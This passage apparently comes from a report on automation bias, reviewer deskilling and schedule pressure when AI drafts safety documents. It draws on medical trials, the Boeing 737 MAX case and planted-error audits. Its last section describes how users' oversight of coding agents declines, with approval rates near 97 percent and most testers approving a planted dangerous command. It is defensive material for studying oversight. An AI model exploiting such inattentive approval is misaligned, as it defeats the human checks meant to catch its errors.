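Training in using language models does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73 percent, while the group with unaltered recommendations scored 85 percent. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

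Other trials found clear benefits. Stein cites *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians assessed a case of chest pain with help from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians in Spain and simulated patients. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses per patient. At least one was correct in 62 percent of cases without AI and 75 percent with it. The benefit in ordinary practice may be smaller, because the physicians without AI could not look anything up either. One of the researchers works for the company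 that makes the tool.

This trial also shows that deference is easy to overestimate. When physicians worked without AI, the software still produced suggestions, but the physicians never saw them. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, these physicians still agreed with it 39 percent of the time, presumably because difficult cases mislead both people and software. Physicians who saw the wrong suggestion agreed with it 56 percent of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. If an engineer and an AI both rate a hazard too low, the engineer may have made the mistake independently.

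Not all results like these favour more human checking. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared 50 physicians with and without a language model and found almost no difference, with scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, summarise a review of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

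This is a good reason to let software match requirements with tests, or do similar tasks, by itself once it has proved more accurate than the engineers. But it doesn't justify ending the review of hazard tables, because the physicians' cases had known answers and nobody has yet shown that AI is better than engineers at hazard analysis.

Some evidence also suggests that professionals defer less in their own work than in experiments. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the outcome. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient wrote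 notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. The physicians who had the assessment evidently weren't copying it, but the similarity of the notes doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error in it.

### Review that takes months

Most of these experiments gave people seconds or minutes for each decision. A regulator's reviewers may have months, which ought to help, since time pressure encourages shortcuts. But reviewers don't have to be rushed for the drift that Stein fears, in which they get used to a reliable tool, accept its summaries and leave the checking to each other.

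After two years with such a tool, a reviewer may even come to treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. If the AI lists no problem with the lifting tests in the care robot's safety case, the reviewer concludes that there is none, although the software may be unable to detect an unrepresentative test.

Reviewers have the most reason to rely on a summary when it is hardest to check. A summary of 500 dense pages saves weeks, far more than a summary of a clear ten-page report, but few people will compare it with the original because that takes so long. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

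If responsibility is diffuse as well, several signatures on the finished review may represent only one check, or none.

Stein uses two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show how an organisation can cause such failures. Operators of Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as hostile, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in the system's classifications, and that trust to training that had not sufficiently emphasised independent verification. The operators had less than a minute to decide and relied on habits formed over a much longer period.

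Stein's account of regulators is largely an inference from faster-paced work. The evidence on habituation comes from aviation, medicine and similar settings, and the evidence that teams do no better than individuals comes from experiments with automated tasks. The effect in regulatory review could be weaker, because reviewers can reread a document and discuss it with colleagues, or stronger, because they have years to get used to the tool. To find out, a regulator would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch when they first use the AI and again after a year or two.

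### What a falling catch rate looks like

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 entries for the care robot's hazard tables, requirements and safety case, and 50 of them (5 percent) are wrong, not counting missing entries. Assume that reviewers correct every error they notice and never make a correct entry wrong.

| Situation | Errors in the draft | Errors corrected | Errors that reach the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
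| Reviewers catch 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewers catch 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| A better AI is wrong on 2%, and reviewers catch 75% | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The company can count only the errors that reviewers correct. If corrections fall from 40 to 15, either the reviewers have become careless or the AI has improved. The log looks the same either way, but seven times as many errors reach the regulator in the first case as in the second. A manager who has just paid for a newer model will probably assume that the AI has improved. Careless review also takes less time, so it looks like the saving the company wanted.

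The regulator may not notice either. Suppose an assessor examines 20 of the 1,000 entries at random and recognises every error among them. The assessor has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one error if 10 remain in the file, and a 51 percent chance if 35 remain. So even when the company's reviewers have largely stopped looking, the assessor finds nothing wrong about half the time. If the assessor recognises only 30 percent of errors, the 51 percent chance drops to 19 percent, about the same as for a careful assessor with a well-reviewed file.

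Catch rates of 80 and 30 percent are both realistic. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas emissions tables. The workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the definitions. For the care robot, a mistyped force limit is like a swapped digit, while a severity rating that would be right only in a factory is an error that takes understanding to spot.

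The catch rate can therefore fall even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are slips, of which reviewers catch 80 percent, and ten are errors of understanding, of which they catch 30 percent. They catch 35 errors in total, or 70 percent. A newer model makes only five slips but the same ten errors of understanding. The reviewers now catch seven of 15, or 47 percent, but only eight errors get through instead of 15. A company that tracks only the overall catch rate would blame its reviewers for the drop, even though it came from better software.

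Even 35 remaining errors might be fewer than engineers would leave if they wrote all 1,000 entries by hand. To know whether the AI has made the result worse, the company also needs an error rate for its old process.

### Instructions, warnings and explanations

The simplest countermeasure is to tell people to check. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students use the flight simulator with the automated aid, either alone or in pairs. One group was told they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group was also required to verify them, and was taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

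Neither the instruction to verify nor the word on the screen reliably reduced errors. Students who had learned about the bias followed an average of 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 for those who had learned only that they could verify, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Similar training might help the care robot's engineers challenge a wrong rating, but they would probably still overlook a missing hazard.

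Explanations have a poor record too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose by five points when they saw an AI's prediction, but adding an explanation did not reliably raise it further. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, gives a likely reason. It cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

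This is the best argument for linking every AI finding to its source, as Stein recommends. If the draft claims that the robot passed its lifting test, a link to the paragraph that names the gripper lets an engineer see within seconds that the test used the old one. A link to the front page of a 90-page report saves much less effort. But none of these experiments tested such links in safety documents, and access to sources does not guarantee critical reading. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who were allowed to research an AI's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. A link also cannot lead an engineer to a hazard that the AI left out.

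The company should also make it easy to object. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who had to correct every figure they rejected made fewer rejections. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a safety review, however, a missed error may do much more harm than a false alarm, which takes an engineer a few minutes to resolve, so reviewers should be able to flag a doubtful row without rewriting it on the spot. Bonuses are unlikely to make up for a tedious process, since the workers did no better when the most accurate tenth could earn one.

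### Committing to an answer and getting other opinions

*AI Watchdog* reports that interrupting quick acceptance, for example by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed, particularly for participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that in some studies this kind of intervention made the bias worse. Although committing first won't make a reluctant reviewer think, it is worth requiring for important judgements, provided the company keeps the original answer.

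A different approach worked in a trial with physicians trained in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 of them six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, this half saw an accuracy score and a green, amber or red light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice.

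The care robot's company could have other models rate each row of the hazard table in the same way, so that engineers spend more time on the doubtful rows. The trial doesn't show whether the score, the light or the benchmark figure made the difference. Also, if all the models miss the same error, the light will be green for the row that most needs a human reader.

The company could also ask an AI to argue against its own draft. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the AI had got wrong, but not overall. A paragraph on why "low" might be the wrong rating for an arm movement is easy to produce, but reading it may lead an engineer to change a rating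 that was right.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

To find out whether reviewers are still catching errors, the company can plant some. Someone outside the review team adds known errors to the draft, keeps a list of them, and removes any the reviewers missed before the document goes to the regulator. If the reviewers find six of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 30 percent. If they also corrected 15 real errors, the draft probably contained about 50 real errors, of which about 35 remain.

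The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Typing errors are easy to spot, so planting them would make the reviewers seem better at finding real errors than they are. Some planted errors should be plausible ratings for the wrong setting, and others should be deleted rows, such as the one about the robot withdrawing its arms too early.

Ten planted errors are enough to detect a large drop in a reviewer's catch rate, since a reviewer who catches 30 percent on average would find seven or more only about once in a hundred reviews. Ten is too few to detect a modest drop, because a reviewer who catches 80 percent on average will find six or fewer about one time in eight. The company should therefore combine the results of several reviews before judging anyone.

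Stein recommends such blind tests and suggests tracking over time both the results and how often reviewers accept or change the AI's recommendations. He cites no trial showing that the tests also keep reviewers alert. He reports that in aviation, training that exposes people to real automation failures reduces the bias more than warnings do. But Beck and colleagues found that workers who encountered three errors at the start caught no more of the later errors than workers who encountered none. Planted errors are a sound way to measure reviewers' attention, but it is less clear that they improve it.

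### Personal responsibility and a second reviewer

Whether making people accountable helps depends on whether they feel accountable. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, performance did not change significantly. But pilots who reported feeling personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and perhaps careful pilots simply feel more accountable. Stein cites another experiment, published in 2000, in which a personal sense of accountability reduced both kinds of error, while merely following procedures gave less protection.

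Another signature box is therefore unlikely to help much. Stein proposes naming one person for each judgement and having reviewers record their doubts, the alternatives they considered and the points where they disagreed with the AI. Managers must also accept the delays this causes, because an engineer who gets a reputation for holding up projects will soon raise fewer doubts.

A second reviewer adds less than you might expect. In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a second reviewer in an office has other work.

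Two tired reviewers are no substitute for one attentive reviewer. If a draft contains 50 errors and two reviewers each independently catch 30 percent of them, together they catch 51 percent, and 24 or 25 errors still reach the regulator. One reviewer who catches 80 percent leaves only ten. Even if two reviewers each relax because the other is there, each must still catch at least 55 percent to match that one reviewer. In practice they would need to do better, because errors that the first reviewer misses tend to be hard for the second to see too.

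Stein's version of the second reviewer avoids part of this problem by having a qualified person form a judgement on the findings that matter most to safety before seeing the AI's output. Doing this for all 1,000 entries would be too much work, but perhaps 60 of them concern falls, crushing or a robot that doesn't respond to a call for help. The second reviewer could work these out from the design documents and a visit to a user's home before opening the AI's draft to compare.

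## Keeping the time and the skill to check

All these ways of reviewing an AI draft need engineers with the time and skill to look for what is missing. A company can lose that time and skill without anyone deciding to.

### A schedule that keeps shrinking

Siddique calls the loss of time a "time compression ratchet". In Siddique's example, a manager sees an AI produce a preliminary hazard table in minutes and cuts the schedule from 40 hours to 24. The engineers search less, but the finished table looks the same, so the manager concludes that 24 hours is enough and starts from that figure when planning the next robot. Another 40% cut would leave about 14 hours.

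Engineers can also speed up the process themselves. If they skim a tidy draft and finish in 20 hours, they report 20 hours, and the planner uses that figure next time.

Suppose that of the original 40 hours, engineers spent 24 working out how the robot could hurt someone and 16 writing it up. The AI saves 14 hours of writing but adds six hours of checking, so the manager can cut the job to 32 hours without harm. If the manager allows only 24, the engineers have 16 hours left to look for hazards, a third less than before. Managers can easily forget to allow time for checking. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of software developers, found that the time AI saves goes into checking its output and deciding what to check.

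Managers can keep cutting the time for analysis without bad intentions, because each cut seems justified by the apparent success of the one before. Nobody has measured this pattern in safety engineering, and some managers may give the time AI saves back to the analysis.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Schedule pressure can distort a safety analysis even when no AI is involved. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air appears too steep. The pilots of the first aircraft countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

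The transport committee of the US House of Representatives published its final report on the aircraft's design and certification in September 2020. It described a programme under pressure to catch up with the Airbus A320neo, with a countdown clock in a conference room and cuts to the hours planned for testing and simulator work. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to switch without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training turned out to be necessary. According to meeting notes from 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

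The Federal Aviation Administration leaves much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, whom it authorises to act on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, concluded in 2019 that such delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

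One reason was that MCAS had changed. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and a single sensor could trigger it. The US transport department's inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

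Boeing also assessed the failure of the sensors separately from an unwanted movement of the tail. It had pilots experience such a movement in a simulator to judge how dangerous it would be, but it didn't simulate the broken sensor that could cause it. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that a broken sensor would also set off several warnings, which would make it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong.

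Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds and rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The Indonesian investigators noted that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to do a fault tree analysis or a failure mode and effects analysis, either of which might have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

Nobody had reasoned through the whole sequence, in which one sensor fails, several alarms go off, MCAS pushes the nose down, the pilots pull it up, and MCAS pushes it down again. The joint review found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted, and that the documentation was so fragmented that it was hard to assess. Some individuals noticed parts of the problem. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator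 and considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

These investigations don't prove that a longer schedule would have prevented the crashes. The pressure also came from a competitor, rather than from fast drafts leading to ever shorter schedules. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established certification process. If that is right, a company and its regulator can complete every step without anyone thinking through how the parts work together.

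AI could help with this, because software that reads all the documents together might detect that a powerful function depends on one sensor. But it could also let separate teams finish their documents sooner, with less need to talk to each other. The care robot's company should therefore have someone trace a few serious failures from start to finish. For example, if the weight sensor misreads, the robot may withdraw its arms and sound an alarm, and its frightened owner may grab at an arm that is already moving away. The schedule has to include time for this work because no single document covers it.

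### Losing a skill through disuse

More time doesn't help reviewers who no longer know how to search. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995) reports an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. People who had relied on the system took longer to make decisions alone and understood the situation less well. The loss of understanding depended on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to people passively following the system instead of actively working on the problem.

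The participants lacked an up-to-date picture of the situation, a problem Bainbridge had also described in plant operators. The experiment was too short for them to have lost a long-practised skill, so an experienced engineer can have the same problem on the first day of using AI.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether skills fade over months in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but switched it on only on certain days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without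 AI in the three months after.

This is a large drop for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compares two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come or how long the doctors had spent looking. They also warn that some of the drop at the best centres could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

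With AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, also lower than before. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and treated this study as an early signal.

The October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study with a more reassuring result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, even when they worked without AI, while the weaker ones neither improved nor got worse. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system, and a study of one centre can't settle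 the question. Still, the results show that regular use of AI doesn't always erode a skill and may sometimes improve it.

### Never learning the skill

Engineers who use AI while they are still learning may not develop the skills that experienced engineers already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

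Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, reports average scores of 50 percent for the group with AI and 67 percent for the group without. (The paper's difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15 percentage points.) The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code. Programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

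Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

How people used the AI seemed to matter as well. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people who are keener to learn may simply ask more questions.

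A second trial tested whether a company could require people to understand AI-written code before using it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses "epistemic debt" for the gap between a system's complexity and its developers' understanding of it. 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses built a web application for choosing university courses. Some worked by hand, some with unrestricted AI, and some with AI whose code they could insert only after explaining how it worked. A second AI judged the explanations and asked guiding questions until they were good enough. The researcher then introduced a bug, took the AI away and gave everyone 30 minutes to repair the program.

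| How they built the program | Average time to build | Share of functions that worked | People who repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88 minutes | 65% | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 92% | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 65 minutes | 89% | 16 of 26 |

The programs built with AI were almost equally good, so nobody could tell from the programs which developers would be able to make the repair. Requiring explanations added about 16 minutes, but those developers still finished well ahead of the ones who worked by hand, most of whom ran out of time.

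The experiment probably makes the explanations look more useful than they would be in general. The standard question was how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the program stores, and the bug was in such an update. People who had explained this part had in effect practised for the test. The extra delay may also have helped by itself. Sankaranarayanan calculates the debt as 69.3 points for the group with unrestricted AI, by subtracting the percentage of people who made the repair from the percentage of functions that worked. These percentages measure different things, so the result has no clear meaning.

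Other studies also suggest that what the AI replaces matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those who use AI in place of practice can produce the same work as those who use it alongside practice, but have less skill. Yao's data are consistent with the idea that supervised contests prohibiting AI can distinguish the two groups.

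None of this proves that AI is eroding learning across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that large datasets on AI use mostly show people using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

### What applies to safety engineers

The colonoscopy results are hard to apply to safety engineering. Finding an adenoma depends largely on seeing it, and the Polish doctors did hundreds of examinations in a few months. A safety engineer may do five hazard analyses a year and relies more on knowledge and imagination. Such a skill might fade more slowly than a visual one. But the doctors still worked without AI on some days, while an engineer whose company uses AI on every project would get no unaided practice.

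The programming trials are closer to safety engineering, because even engineers who know hazard analysis well are as unfamiliar with each new robot as the programmers were with the Python library. If the AI does the first analysis, the engineers may never learn how the robot moves, what its sensors can misread or how people react to it.

The problem is worse for safety engineers because they get less immediate feedback than programmers. A programmer who makes a mistake often gets an error message within seconds, but nothing alerts an engineer who overlooks a hazard. The programmers without AI probably learned from correcting their errors. An engineer who works alone on a hazard table may repeat the same mistakes for years, so doing the work by hand teaches much less if nobody comments on the result.

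The size of the effects doesn't transfer to safety certification. The programmers took their quiz minutes after finishing the task, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether such a score predicts long-term skill. The AI models were also old. Newer systems can do more of the work without a person writing detailed questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn less from them.

### Which skills a company can let go

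People have given up many skills without regretting it. An engineer who can't do long division doesn't endanger the care robot's owner, and one who uses a calculator makes fewer mistakes. The same could be true of finding adenomas. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the United States, in which AI raised detection rates regardless of the doctors' skill. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up the case for accepting the loss of skill as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but replied that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

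The objection is sound for some skills. A company can safely let one go under these conditions:

- The software has proved at least as accurate as people on the kind of cases the company has, including rare ones.
- Somebody without the skill could still notice a wrong result.
- If the software fails, the work can wait or another method can replace it.
- People don't need the skill for another judgement that they still have to make.

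Calculating the probability at the top of a fault tree meets all four. The arithmetic follows fixed rules, a second program can check it, and an engineer can estimate whether the answer is roughly right. The engineer still has to know what the numbers mean and whether the failures are independent, but doesn't need to do the multiplication by hand.

Searching for hazards doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody has shown that AI is better at it, a hazard missing from the table is hard to notice, and engineers need the knowledge they gain from the search to judge requirements and tests. If a future AI proves better at finding hazards, the search could meet the first condition, but the company would still have to show that it met the others.

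The third condition matters most when people have to take over at short notice. Stein gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew did not recover the plane manually. Stein warns against blaming the crash only on reliance on automation. Safety engineers usually have more time, but if the AI service is down in the week after a serious accident, somebody has to be able to work out whether the other robots are safe to use.

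### Protecting time and practice

Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers in the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Companies can still take reasonable steps, as long as they check whether the steps work.

To stop the schedule from shrinking, the company can fix a minimum time for the search before anyone has seen the AI's draft. Siddique suggests deriving this minimum from the formula for AI-first work, but with the assumed values, the formula's result stays below the unaided engineer's even on a full schedule, so it gives no minimum. The company could better base the minimum on its own records, with engineers noting when they find each serious hazard during a few analyses without AI. If they still find some after 20 hours, a minimum of 16 hours is too short.

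If the 40-hour analysis in the example keeps all 24 hours of search, it takes 32 hours with AI. Over 20 analyses a year, the company saves 160 hours compared with working by hand, but it would have saved 320 by cutting each job to 24 hours. Someone who isn't responsible for the delivery date should approve any reduction in search time. A minimum search time can't make people think, and some will spend it on something else, but it removes one reason for not searching.

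Stein recommends that organisations regularly do selected reviews without AI. Engineers who make their own hazard list before they see the AI's already get much of this practice, so their company needs separate exercises mainly for work in which the AI goes first. Doing two of its 20 analyses a year entirely by hand, at 40 hours each instead of 32, adds 16 hours. The company can run the AI afterwards, so the robot's users lose nothing and the engineers learn what they missed. It also has to keep the source data, older analysis tools and written procedures available, which costs money even in years when nobody needs them.

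Trainees need more unaided work because they have no earlier practice. One developer in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* submitted code in the first month that the AI had "basically" written, then couldn't explain in the review why it was structured that way. A trainee in safety engineering could do the first three analyses by hand, with comments from an experienced colleague, and then use AI as long as they explain each important row. An explanation such as "The robot keeps its arms in place so that the person is safe" only restates the requirement. A useful explanation describes how the robot could wrongly conclude that the person is standing and what would happen next.

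This measure probably takes the most time, because it occupies experienced engineers as well as the trainee. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, explaining the code took about a third longer than using AI freely, even with automated grading of the answers. Most participants also found it annoying at first. Doctors face similar demands on their time. Bisschops, Fuccio and colleagues have drawn up a curriculum for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy because the society saw a critical need for structured training in using AI.

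Finally, the company should track how many valid hazards its engineers find that the AI did not. Siddique also calls for measuring such independent discoveries. Like a fall in corrections, a fall in this number is ambiguous, but the analyses done by hand help to explain it:

| Hazards engineers add to the AI's list | Share of known hazards they find by hand | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 12 to 4 | Stays at about 80% | The AI has improved, or engineers search less when they have its draft |
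| Falls from 12 to 4 | Falls from 80% to 50% | The engineers are losing skill |
| Stays at about 12 | Falls from 80% to 50% | The AI's list may be hiding a loss of skill |

In the first case, the company can test the AI again on a product with known hazards. If the AI finds no more than before, the engineers still have the skill but aren't using it, and the company should look at the schedule or have the engineers make their list first.

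A panel has to decide which hazards are valid, which might take a day for each analysis. The numbers will also vary a lot, because robots differ and a company does few analyses, so a trend over two years is more informative than a single bad result. Managers shouldn't reward engineers for a high count, or they will soon receive long lists of minor hazards such as pinched fingers. It is safer to count only the hazards that led someone to change the design, a requirement or a test.

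## How AI companies review work that AI now does

AI does a larger share of the work at the companies that build it than in most safety engineering offices, and those companies log how their engineers and customers supervise it. Their data therefore give an early view of what happens to human review once AI does most of the drafting.

### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. According to the news site Infobae, which covered the filing, Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

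This figure counts code regardless of how much it matters. A 2025 discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes the argument that such shares exaggerate productivity gains, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. For example, an engineer who spends a morning deciding on one line and then has Claude write 500 lines of tests has written 0.2 percent of the code.

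Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated each from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

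"Led" corresponds to AL4, at which the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5. The scale doesn't measure how closely people supervise, so work could count as led by Claude whether an engineer examined it for an hour or approved it with little scrutiny. The ratings may also overstate Claude's role, because transcripts record its actions but often omit an engineer's thinking.

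According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure and Anthropic's 90 percent could both describe the same code. If an engineer asks an AI to fix a fault, rejects its first attempt and accepts the second, the AI has written every line and the engineer has, in the ordinary sense of the word, steered it.

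A human may still have reviewed the other 12 percent or so of changes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's developers review AI-generated code. Neither the 88 nor the 90 percent figure measures how many errors reviewers find.

### How users supervise a coding agent

More detailed data come from Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user for permission each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. By August they approved 97 percent, according to 量子位's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures. When Claude instead presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39 percent of the time.

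Many users also let Claude run without any approvals. In another 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users had apparently moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

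Anthropic's own staff also came to give Claude less oversight. Anthropic (2025) compared 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions without a human message rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Anthropic concluded that Claude required less oversight, but the transcripts don't directly show whether it did.

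Some of that decline could reflect better instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knows about the subject, the more work Claude does per instruction. So people can supervise well with few messages, but this depends on expertise, and the programming trials suggest that people acquire less of it when AI writes their code.

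### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

A high approval rate may mean that the AI rarely proposes anything bad or that the user has stopped reading. Suppose Claude makes 1,000 requests:

| Situation | Requests the user should refuse | Requests the user refuses | Approval rate | Bad requests that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals and an attentive user | 30 | 30 | 97% | 0 |
| Worse proposals and an inattentive user | 200 | 30 | 97% | 170 |

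Telling these situations apart requires knowing which requests were bad without relying on the user's answer. Experts could re-examine a random sample of approved requests, or the company could plant requests it knows are bad. Response times also help, because a user who approves a 20-line command in one second can't have read it.

In an Anthropic test described by 量子位, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. An automatic filter would have blocked it in 937 cases (89 percent). The testers refused about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after more than 50 requests, while the filter's rate did not change.

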